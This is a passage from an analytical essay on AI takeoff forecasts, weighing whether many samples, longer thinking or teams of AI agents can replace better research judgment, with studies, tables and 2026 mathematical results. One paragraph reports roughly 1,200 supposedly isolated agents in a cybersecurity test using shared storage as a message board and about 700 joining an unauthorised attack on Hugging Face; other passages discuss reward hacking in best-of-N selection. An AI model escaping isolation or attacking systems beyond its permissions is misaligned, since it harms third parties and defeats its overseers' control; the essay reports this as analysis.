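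A company also has to train new models before it can benefit from most of its discoveries. Davidson and Houlden tested how much this matters with a version of their model in which training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Developers shorten training by giving up some of their efficiency gains. On the median assumptions, the pace then doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five. This hardly changes the results, and the chance of fitting at least ten years of AI progress into one year is a little under one in five either way.

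That result depends on developers continuing to shorten training runs. A better algorithm might need fewer steps, but spreading a run over more chips doesn't help with steps that have to wait for earlier ones. If algorithms stop reducing the number of those steps, only faster chips can shorten the run, and a software intelligence explosion by definition involves no new hardware.

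## Can many attempts or longer thinking replace better judgment?

A company can get better results from an AI model without improving the model, either by running it many times on one problem and keeping the best result or by letting it think longer before it answers. If either method produced choices as good as a better researcher's, a forecast could treat extra copies and extra speed as a source of quality. AI 2027 does this when it credits a larger workforce with better research taste.

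### Generating and selecting

Many attempts help only if at least one produces a good answer and there is a way to identify that answer. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call these requirements coverage and precision in *Large Language Monkeys*.

Coverage follows a simple formula. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

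1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a one in a hundred chance of success on each attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance is one in a million, it needs about three million attempts to reach the same 95%. More attempts don't help if the model can never produce the answer.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that an average success rate can make it look easier than it is to replace better judgment with many attempts. Suppose that a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts on a set of problems. If it has a 10% chance on every problem, 50 attempts at each will solve about 99.5% of them. If it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, 50 attempts at each will still solve only 10%.

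Precision matters just as much. Suppose that the value of research ideas is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that one idea in a thousand is worth at least 100 times the median. The table shows the typical value of the idea a judge picks, as a multiple of the median. The perfect judge sees each idea's true value. The weaker judge's estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values on a logarithmic scale.

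| Ideas considered | Perfect judge | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 100 | 39 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 117 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 17 |

Even the perfect judge gains less from each further tenfold increase in the number of ideas. The weaker judge needs a thousand ideas to do slightly better than the perfect judge does with ten, and about nine billion to match the perfect judge with a thousand. These figures depend on how widely ideas vary, but under any such spread the weaker judge's multiple is only the square root of the perfect judge's.

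### Lifland's draft model

In early 2024, Lifland wrote a simulation of AI research that defines taste as the number of experiments a team compares before choosing one. *Pseudocode for the model* describes ten research teams choosing from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has a running time, the hours of work it needs, and a true benefit, the factor by which it would multiply the efficiency of the company's algorithms. A team with taste T draws T experiments at random and runs the one with the greatest benefit relative to the serial time it takes, so a team with a taste of 1 picks at random.

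Under this definition, quality is equivalent to quantity plus perfect judgment, because the team knows what each experiment would achieve before running it. The definition also assumes that drawing and comparing candidates uses no resources. In a real laboratory, the only sure way to learn an experiment's value is to run it, so a team that tried to imitate a taste of 10 by running ten experiments would use about ten times as much compute as a researcher who really had that taste and ran only one.

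In this model, too, a tenfold increase in taste produces less than a tenfold increase in progress. With the spread of values in the table above, raising taste from 1 to 10 makes the typical choice nine times as valuable, but raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 makes the choice only 2.5 times as valuable. The model was a draft with a long list of things to fix, and AI 2027 mentions it only as a promising approach that the forecasters had no time to explore.

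### A million Earths

Selection can also work on researchers instead of ideas, with each person counting as an attempt. AI 2027 speculates that one Earth in a thousand or a million would have a researcher with ten times the taste of today's best. Such a researcher would need a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same progress.

The model that AI Futures Project published in December 2025 makes it possible to check the claim. It assumes that taste is lognormal across researchers and that a researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median, about one in a thousand, has 3.7 times the median's taste. Every further 3.1 standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7 again:

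| Taste, relative to the median researcher | Standard deviations above the median | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 times | 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 times | 5.5 | 1 in 40 million |
| 37 times | 8.6 | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 1 in 10²⁷ |

The claim is about a researcher with ten times the taste of today's best. If today's best is one in a thousand, that researcher would have 37 times the median taste and be about one in 10¹⁷. A million Earths would have plenty of researchers with only ten times the median taste.

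Suppose that each Earth has 1,000 researchers at the leading companies. The best researcher across a thousand Earths would have about twice the taste of today's best, and the best across a million Earths would have about 3.4 times as much. Finding somebody with ten times as much would take more than a hundred trillion Earths. If all eight billion people count as potential researchers, the gains are smaller, at 1.5 times for a thousand Earths and 2.2 times for a million, because the best person on one Earth would already be much further above the median.

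The claim can still hold if exceptional taste is more common than a lognormal curve implies. Under a power law with the same median and the same level of taste for the one-in-a-thousand researcher, the chance of having more than t times the median taste is ½ × t^(−4.75) for t above 1. The best researcher on a thousand Earths would then be about 4 times better than today's best, and the best on a million Earths about 18 times better, so the claimed factor of 10 lies between the two.

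The two curves pass through the same two points and separate only beyond the best researchers anyone has met, so surveying existing staff provides little evidence for one over the other. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe taste as heavy-tailed and call this argument highly speculative, but their later lognormal assumption doesn't support it.

Even if the argument is right, it shows only that minds better than the best humans' are possible. A million near-identical copies of one AI model would have a much narrower range of minds than the people of a million Earths.

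### Buying skill with search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave an early measurement of how far repeated search can substitute for a better player. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players place tokens and try to connect opposite sides of the board. A network proposes moves, and a search program looks ahead from those moves before choosing one. Jones varied the amount of training and, on a 9 × 9 board, the amount of search, from 1 to 512 positions per move.

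Ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search with no loss of playing strength. A poorly trained network could therefore match a better one by searching more, but only up to a point, because each network's strength levelled off as the search grew.

Jones noticed that a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. The same is true in a game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. Perhaps skill at Hex amounts to having a larger pool of strategies and picking the best, although Jones treats the similarity as a coincidence until other games show it too.

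Hex suits this trade unusually well because its rules are simple, every game ends with a clear winner, and a program can play through a promising sequence of moves using almost no computation.

### Sampling language models thousands of times

Brown and colleagues ran the equivalent test on language models, with up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose on all five main tasks. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On a benchmark of real software bugs, where each repository's own tests check the fix, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

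Sampling a weaker model several times can also solve more faults for less money than running a stronger model once. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, the curves for models in the same family had about the same shape but were shifted sideways. Within a family, a weaker model therefore needed roughly a fixed multiple of a better model's attempts to reach the same coverage, which is very close to how Lifland's draft defines taste. Exceptions included eight Pythia models that solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

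These results measure coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, so reaching the same accuracy would require a judge that always picks a correct attempt when there is one. On MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and for 98.44% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried to choose an answer without access to the correct ones, by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. The method that improved most with more attempts got 40.50% of problems right with 100 attempts and 41.41% with 10,000.

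*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of such experiments, recommends reporting coverage, how often the system selects a correct answer when one is available, and how often the answer it returns is correct. For Llama on MATH, the rate of selecting an available correct answer fell from about 49% to 42% as the number of attempts increased a hundredfold. The additional correct answers came from the hardest problems, where they were rare among thousands of wrong ones.

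### Why voting and scoring stop helping

Bay and Yearick explain why voting plateaus. Suppose that 30% of a model's attempts give the correct answer, 40% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. A vote among thousands of attempts is almost always wrong, because it picks the most common answer. Bay and Yearick conclude that a vote settles within a few dozen attempts, after which more sampling only makes the leading answer more certain to win. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that in the worst case the problem remains even if an accurate reward model weights the votes.

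Choosing the answer that a reward model scores highest can find a rare good answer that a vote would miss, but it can also select a wrong one. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers produce the most extreme scores. If the scores of incorrect answers vary widely enough, a large sample will contain a wrong answer that scores higher than any correct one. More attempts then make the final choice worse, a failure known as reward hacking. This never happens with the weaker judge in the earlier table, because its errors are equally large for good and bad ideas.

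A research director who asks an AI for ten thousand proposals faces the same danger, because the proposal that scores highest may be the one whose flaws the scorer is least able to detect.

### Thinking for longer

Longer thinking can help where more attempts don't, because a model can build on its earlier steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared the two on tasks that require carrying out a long series of steps correctly. At each turn, some models from Google's Gemma 3 family reasoned step by step, while others answered directly many times and took a vote, using about the same number of tokens. Voting helped only slightly, far less than step-by-step reasoning.

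In contrast, *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that forcing three small open models to keep thinking raised their accuracy at first and then lowered it. Whenever a model was about to stop thinking, the experimenters removed its stop signal and added the word "Wait". Running several separate lines of reasoning was consistently more accurate for the same total amount of thinking. The method is artificial because it makes a model continue after it has finished, and a model trained to think for long periods might do better.

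The two results are reasonably consistent. In a long calculation, each step depends on the one before, so separate attempts can't divide the work. A short mathematics question often has several ways to reach the same answer, and a fresh start can avoid a mistake that more thinking would only build on.

Thinking also can't supply facts that a model lacks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that some thinking can improve a model's factual answers, but that the benefit levels off as the model thinks longer. Research taste depends partly on knowing facts, such as which methods failed in larger models. A researcher who doesn't know them may have to run the experiment, however long they think beforehand.

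All three studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact points where the gains stopped are out of date. The 2026 mathematical results show how much further the same methods can go with strong models.

### What the 2026 proofs cost in attempts

Generating many attempts and selecting the successful ones works best in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A company can easily discard any number of failed attempts and be sure that a proof that passes the check is correct.

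In August 2026, Anthropic reported an advance on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros describe how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on a particular line, and a research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. A staff member who isn't a mathematician had asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all of them lie on that line. It tried 650 ideas without success. The staff member, who contributed little more than encouragement, asked it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They ran thousands of numerical checks, reviewed one another's work and explored fewer approaches in much more depth.

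The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output. One copy running at the 400 tokens a second that AI 2027 forecasts could write that much in less than a day. That is a small amount of text for a result of this kind, and 650 quick ideas had achieved nothing, so the success looks more like persistence by a capable model than a huge search. However, the second session could draw on what the first had ruled out, so the comparison isn't clean.

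OpenAI used far more copies for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that they can. Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, reports that the company used thousands of agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the figures as 10,000 agents and 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, their combined working time was about 100 years, roughly 400 times that of the 60 copies of Claude in their day and a half.

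Humans contributed more to some of the other results. A mathematician at the University of Chicago suggested the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, to Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the World Cup final in July, and Alpöge then posted a disproof. A single valid counterexample refutes such a conjecture, and it can be very hard to find but easy to check.

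Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and Alpöge chose the line of attack. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which he describes combining two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting. He guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem, and from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says one of Claude's suggestions, about how long a certain chain of constructions should be, is enough to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. The letter's timeline runs for about six weeks, starting with a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6.

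A suggestion like that is an example of better thinking, whatever produced it. Blind search would never reach one of these proofs, so the models must be good at deciding what to try. But the published accounts don't show how much of the success came from that skill and how much from the amount of effort. A direct test would be to give an older model the same problem and vastly more attempts. If it also succeeded, that would show that more attempts can replace better judgment on that problem.

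The successes also provide little evidence of how often such runs fail. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, but the success rate depends on how many problems its models attempted. Solving a problem that people had named in advance is stronger evidence than solving whichever problems turned out to be easy. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem named in advance.

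A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads anywhere useful. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a test for finished work may not help choose between unfinished pieces. The models that found these proofs had to choose which incomplete arguments deserved more effort, which is at least related to research taste.

### When the check is an experiment

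Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. Williams thinks they may not extend far beyond subjects such as mathematics and coding. Whether they extend to AI research depends largely on how quickly and cheaply a laboratory can learn if an idea was good.

Although the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, independent mathematicians confirmed it the day after Alpöge released it. Research directions can take much longer to test. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible directions, a fair test of each takes a week, and it has enough compute for ten tests at a time. Testing them all would take nearly two years. More copies of the AI could write proposals faster, but they wouldn't speed up the testing.

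Laboratories get around this with imperfect tests that need little compute. AI 2027 describes researchers trying an idea in a very small training run, then in a larger one, and adding it to the main model only if it keeps working. This lets a company consider many more ideas, and for a change that makes training a little more efficient, it may work almost as well as a proof checker does for mathematics. The method works less well for ideas that help only large models, because they will fail the first test, and it can also favour ideas that help only small ones.

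Some research directions can't be tested quickly. A new training method might look worse than the old one for a year and then overtake it, and its value may depend on what other people build on it. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) names health care and engineering design as other fields where it is hard to benefit from sampling more answers because there is no easy way to check them.

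Kokotajlo and Lifland are fairly optimistic that AI can be trained in research judgment. They point out that much programming work has no clear right answer either, such as writing secure, clean code that does what the project's lead scientist meant. If developers have learned to train AI for that, the same methods might work for research with a little adjustment. The analogy is reasonable for small decisions, because a senior researcher can review a plan in an hour, much as they would code. It is weaker for big decisions, where senior researchers disagree and it takes years to find out who was right.

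### Training on the best attempts

Selecting the best of many attempts has to be repeated for each new problem unless the model learns from the results. Developers can make the gain last by training the model on the best attempts. The improved model then makes better attempts, which can be used for further training. An answer that used to appear once in a thousand attempts may come to appear once in ten, and another thousand attempts may then solve harder problems.

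AlphaZero, the method that Jones used for Hex, works this way. The network and the search together play better than the network alone, so their games give the network examples to learn from. Training starts with random play and needs no human games. Jones's networks learned to play almost perfectly on a 9 × 9 board in about three hours on one graphics card. The searches done during training did lastingly improve the networks' judgment, since a network with more training could match a less trained one while searching far less.

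Without further training, a model may not get better at a task by repeating it. In an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, leading models played the board game *Earthborne Rangers* 30 times without improving and scored far below expert humans. One game is limited evidence, but an AI that learned nothing from its first 30 research projects would be a poor substitute for an experienced human researcher.

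Training also preserves the judge's mistakes. A model that learns from majority votes will give its usual answers more often, including the wrong ones, and one that learns from a flawed reward model will get better at producing whatever that model scores too highly. The Hex networks avoided this problem because their records of wins and losses were perfect, and checking proofs with Lean avoids it in mathematics.

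Research directions also provide few results to learn from. Jones allowed up to two billion training samples for the largest Hex board. A company that finished 1,000 experiments a week would need about 38,000 years to collect that many. A language model can learn from far fewer because it starts with much of what people have written about past research, and some lessons from small experiments should carry over to large ones. But each new example still requires an experiment, and the most important examples require the most expensive experiments.

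## Can organised groups of AI agents match one better researcher?

When copies of an AI attempt a problem separately, somebody has to pick the best result. An organised group can do more, because its members divide the work, share what they find and combine the results. The group could make up for its members' weaker judgment if they worked together well and made different mistakes.

### Competence and coordination

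Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model firms that can employ people, AI agents or both. They separate two abilities that a worker brings to a firm. *Competence* is skill at the work itself, such as coding or writing. *Coordination* is skill at working with others, which includes communicating clearly and understanding shared norms. In their main example, a firm of m workers has

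output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1).

Here L is the firm's competence and c is the average coordination of its members. The second factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. The third combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the cost of having to pay attention to more of them. If c is below 1, the cost eventually wins, and output per worker peaks at

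best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

Ordinary specialists in the example have a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm size is six members. If their coordination were 0.97, the level of a talented coordinator, the best size would be about 57. More competent workers raise output at every firm size but don't change the best size.

A mixed group can be more competent than any of its members. In an example from Imas and colleagues, each coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and each writer the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which is pulled down by weak skills, so a coder alone has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this *mosaic intelligence*. Copies of a single model can't achieve it, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses.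 Even in a mixed firm, the average coding skill never exceeds that of the best coder, so this part of the model describes members making up for each other's weaknesses, rather than a group having ideas that no member could have.

The model defines three ways AI could exceed human abilities. An AI is *supercompetent* if it is better than every human at every kind of productive work. It is *supercooperative* if a firm made up only of its copies produces more per copy as it grows, without limit. It is *superintelligent* if it surpasses every mix of abilities, including coordination, that a group of humans could have on average. In the introductory example, a superintelligence must also be supercooperative, but the general definition doesn't require this. Supercompetence is close to Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence, while supercooperation would make a collective superintelligence much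 easier to build.

### Growing without limit

In the example, an AI becomes supercooperative when its coordination, c, exceeds 1. The exponent c − 1 is then positive, so each additional copy helps its colleagues more than it distracts them.

An AI can pass this threshold without coordinating better than the best humans. In one of the paper's illustrations, coordination is 1.5 for human coordinators and rises from 0.95 to 1.02 for the AI. A firm of those humans would gain even more from growth, but it would soon run out of people to hire. A firm using the AI can keep growing, even with worse coordinators, because it can rent as many copies as it wants.

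Output per copy may rise without limit as a firm grows, but extremely slowly. Once the gains from dividing the work have levelled off, a firm with a coordination of 1.02 has to become about a million billion (2^50) times larger to double its output per copy. At 1.1, it has to become 1,024 times larger.

The result also requires strong assumptions: the same growth law holds at every size, each copy costs the same however many the firm rents, and buyers want enormous amounts of the product. Imas and colleagues describe supercooperation as a stylised mathematical property, and they expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent one firm from growing without end. The model also treats output as a quantity of one product. Producing more of it per copy makes a firm more efficient, but it doesn't show that the firm can solve a problem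 that no single copy can solve.

For large firms, total output in the example grows roughly as m^c. Coordination therefore plays the same role as λ, the exponent forecasters use for parallel research, and supercooperation means a λ above 1. Present-day systems seem far below that. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the exponent for teams of AI agents is between 0.48 and 0.68, so 30 agents would be equivalent to between 5 and 10. Davidson and Houlden's guess of 0.6 is within this range. Ord's estimate leaves out the time a team saves, which is often the main reason to use one.

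Copies of an AI can share their memories more directly than people can, but this gets harder when they have a lot to share. In a forum comment, Ord points out that GPT-5.6 Sol has a context window of only a million tokens. If ten agents each fill 900,000 tokens with their own thoughts, none of them can read the others' thoughts in full, so they have to exchange summaries. But a single agent that thinks for many millions of tokens also has to keep summarising its own earlier work, so Ord suspects that groups could be more competitive on very long tasks.

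### Teams of agents against a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately and pooled their answers, and in others they debated as equals. In the rest they reported to a coordinating agent, and in some of these they could also talk to each other.

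| Task | Single agent's average success | Change with a team, by type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, and they average out at −0.3%.

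Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can study regulation and news, another can read company filings and a third can look at operations. In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent can build a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. When a team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, only the crafting agent was needed, and the messages used up much of the team's budget.

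Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, since some teams did slightly better on workplace tasks even though a single agent already did well on them. The effect of a high single-agent success rate is also hard to separate from the effect of steps that depend on one another, because the Minecraft planning problems have both.

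The general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems per configuration for software bugs and command-line tasks, and their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results on new configurations. Their figure for how much uncoordinated teams amplify errors, 17-fold, which Imas and colleagues repeat, is an estimate of extra computing work based on token use. Teams actually failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

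The computing budgets weren't really equal either. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users* (2026) points out that single agents took an average of 7.2 turns and teams with a coordinator took 27.7. A stricter test would cap the whole team's tokens, including its internal messages, as the newer paper does. The teams' extra turns make their gains in finance less impressive and their losses in planning more striking.

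When total computation is fixed, a larger team leaves less for each agent. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes this as a choice between making one agent stronger and running more agents. The better choice depends partly on how quickly a single agent improves with more computation. Splitting the computation sacrifices a lot of performance if that agent would improve quickly, but may be better if it has almost stopped improving.

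Some of a team's advantage may come from how developers organise its instructions. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of specialised skills can perform about as well as a team while using far fewer tokens. The method works less well when the library contains many easily confused skills.

Larger teams can also become less efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in web-development tests, token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose again in larger teams. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the software each team wrote.

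### Can weaker models replace a stronger one?

A group of weaker models has beaten a stronger one on at least one well-known test. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), Junlin Wang and colleagues had several open models answer the same request, read one another's answers and write better ones. The group scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, although it used many more model calls. The benefit may not have come from combining different models, since *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from the single best model scored more than six points higher than combining answers from different models. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge which answers are preferable, so its scores are weak evidence of research ability.

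A larger experiment at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, tested weaker models in a different role. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how groups of agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without seeing the original code or tests. Planning agents divided up the work, and other agents wrote the code. In some groups a leading model did both jobs, while in others it only planned and a cheaper model wrote the code.

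All these groups eventually passed the whole test suite, but their costs ranged from $1,339 for Opus 4.8 with cheaper workers to $10,565 for GPT-5.5 in both roles. Lin concludes that a large task needs the best model at only a few moments, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions. This suggests that a company can save money by using its best model for fewer decisions. It doesn't show that weaker models can make the key decisions, since every group had a strong planner. Lin also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone but graded those runs only informally, so the experiment can't show whether a group outperformed one strong agent.

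The experiment provides better evidence about coordination. Lin ran an older and a newer system for organising the agents, with the same models and time limit. After four hours, the newer system's groups passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, while the older system's passed between 11% and 77%. With Grok 4.5, the older system produced more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits before Lin paused it in its second hour. Its agents had also written three separate packages for the same database language. The newer system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. It made planners record their decisions in shared documents and gave conflicts to a neutral agent to resolve.

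Better tools can therefore make the same agents much more useful as a group, which supports Trammell's view that the limit on parallel work can rise. It is less clear how much coordination contributed to the mathematical discoveries of 2026. Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to what a single agent can do over a long period. They also report that during training, groups of agents easily fall into working independently instead of dividing the work.

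### Copies share blind spots

Good communication can also spread a mistake. Imas and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages based on false beliefs about how the test would grade them, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The episode resembles, on a small scale, Bostrom's efficient collective that gets a big question wrong.

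Agents that never communicate can still make the same mistakes. Suppose that N agents each estimate the value of a research idea, that their errors have variance σ², and that the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Adding agents shrinks the second term but not the first. A group is therefore only as good as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

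independent agents, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth | 10,000 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Whether the agents make the same errors matters a lot for research taste. In the earlier example of choosing among a thousand ideas, the weaker judge, whose estimates had a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, typically picked an idea worth 11 times the median, compared with 117 times for a perfect judge. If a hundred such judges made independent errors and averaged their estimates, they would pick an idea worth about 109 times the median. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, even an unlimited number of them would reach only about 20 times the median. A single judge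 whose estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values would do better, at about 28 times.

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used the same formula to measure how varied the answers of up to 30 agents were. When copies of a small open model debated, their answers were only as varied as those of about 1.2 independent agents on two multiple-choice tests, and 1.8 on mathematics word problems. On one of the multiple-choice tests, the copies were already close to full agreement before they talked (0.97 out of 1). On the word problems, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78 with discussion.

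Some of this agreement is harmless, because agents that all find the right answer also agree. A better measure of shared blind spots is whether the agents get the same questions right and wrong. Every arrangement of copies also reached a ceiling by that measure on the word problems. Debate helped individual agents correct mistakes, but they improved about as much when Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the other agents' answers with answers to unrelated questions. Most of the benefit seems to have come from agents rechecking their own work.

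Among the changes they tested, only mixing models from different families raised the ceiling. But different models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so random mistakes would match only a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern continues, varied groups may become harder to assemble as AI improves.

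Shared blind spots matter less when agents build different parts of a program, because that work doesn't depend on averaging their opinions. They matter more when a group has to choose a research direction or review a plan. Lin found that no single kind of reviewer caught every error in the SQLite project, so his group combined reviewers that used different models or saw different information. A laboratory could do the same with research proposals, although this would help only as far as the reviewers noticed different flaws.

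### Kasparov against the World and teams in science

Human groups provide some evidence that a crowd can compete with a better individual. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The World team had a day to vote on each move. Its members shared analysis on a public forum, and four young experts recommended moves. One of these experts, 15-year-old Irina Krush, did much of the collecting and organising of the best ideas. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

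Hardly any of those players could have given Kasparov such a hard game alone, so the group clearly played better than most of its members would have. The game is weaker evidence about copies of an AI, because the players had different knowledge and ideas. Some of them were also very strong, and they could use chess programs. They had far more time per move than in a normal game, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. The group also depended on a few people to recognise good analysis. When a delay near the end kept Krush's recommendation off the website, the voters chose a weaker move.

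Science offers much more data, though it is harder to interpret. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They considered a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the earlier work it built on. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed recent and popular ideas. Most of the difference remained when the study compared the same people in smaller and larger teams.

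The study's finding fits the idea that large groups are better at carrying out a plan than at finding a new direction. But citations are an imperfect measure of new ideas, and scientists may form large teams because a project already has a clear direction and needs many people. So the study doesn't show that adding people makes a team less original. Nor does it show that splitting thousands of AI copies into small teams would make them more original, since the teams might all have the same ideas.

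### Superintelligence from a large collective

Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger models, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself. Several of these routes could happen together. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI that only imitates human thinking could surpass people because it communicates quickly and can run as many copies.

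The case for this route starts with an estimate by Genewein and colleagues that effective compute grows about tenfold each year, because chips get 1.5 times better, spending on them grows 2.5 times and algorithms become three times as efficient. Ten more years at this rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so for every AI instance that can run today, there could be more instances than there are people. Their definition of ASI compares it with large groups of experts, so a collective might meet it even if no member were much better than a human expert.

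Genewein and colleagues discuss several frictions that could slow progress:

- Spending on chips may not keep growing so fast.
- More advanced models may each need much more computing power, leaving fewer instances.
- Companies may use the extra computing power for research or simulations instead of running more agents.
- Tasks that still need humans could become bottlenecks.
- Each new gain in ability may take exponentially more computing power.
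- High-quality training data could run out, though AI systems may be able to generate more by interacting with simulations and the real world.

They regard the size of these effects as an open question.

Poor coordination would reduce the benefit of a huge AI collective but might not stop it from reaching the standard of human experts. If Ord's range of exponents held for 10 billion agents, they would do as much useful work as 60,000 to 6 million agents that lost no effort to coordination. Nobody has tested groups close to that size. Human experts also lose effort to coordination, so the AI collective would only have to outperform them with those losses included.

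Correlated errors are a more serious obstacle if the task depends on judgment. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the opinions of 10 billion agents is no more accurate than averaging those of two independent ones. To match a much better researcher at choosing experiments, the collective would need members that think differently from one another, or a way to test ideas that doesn't depend on their shared opinion.

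## How do takeoff models turn computing gains into capability?

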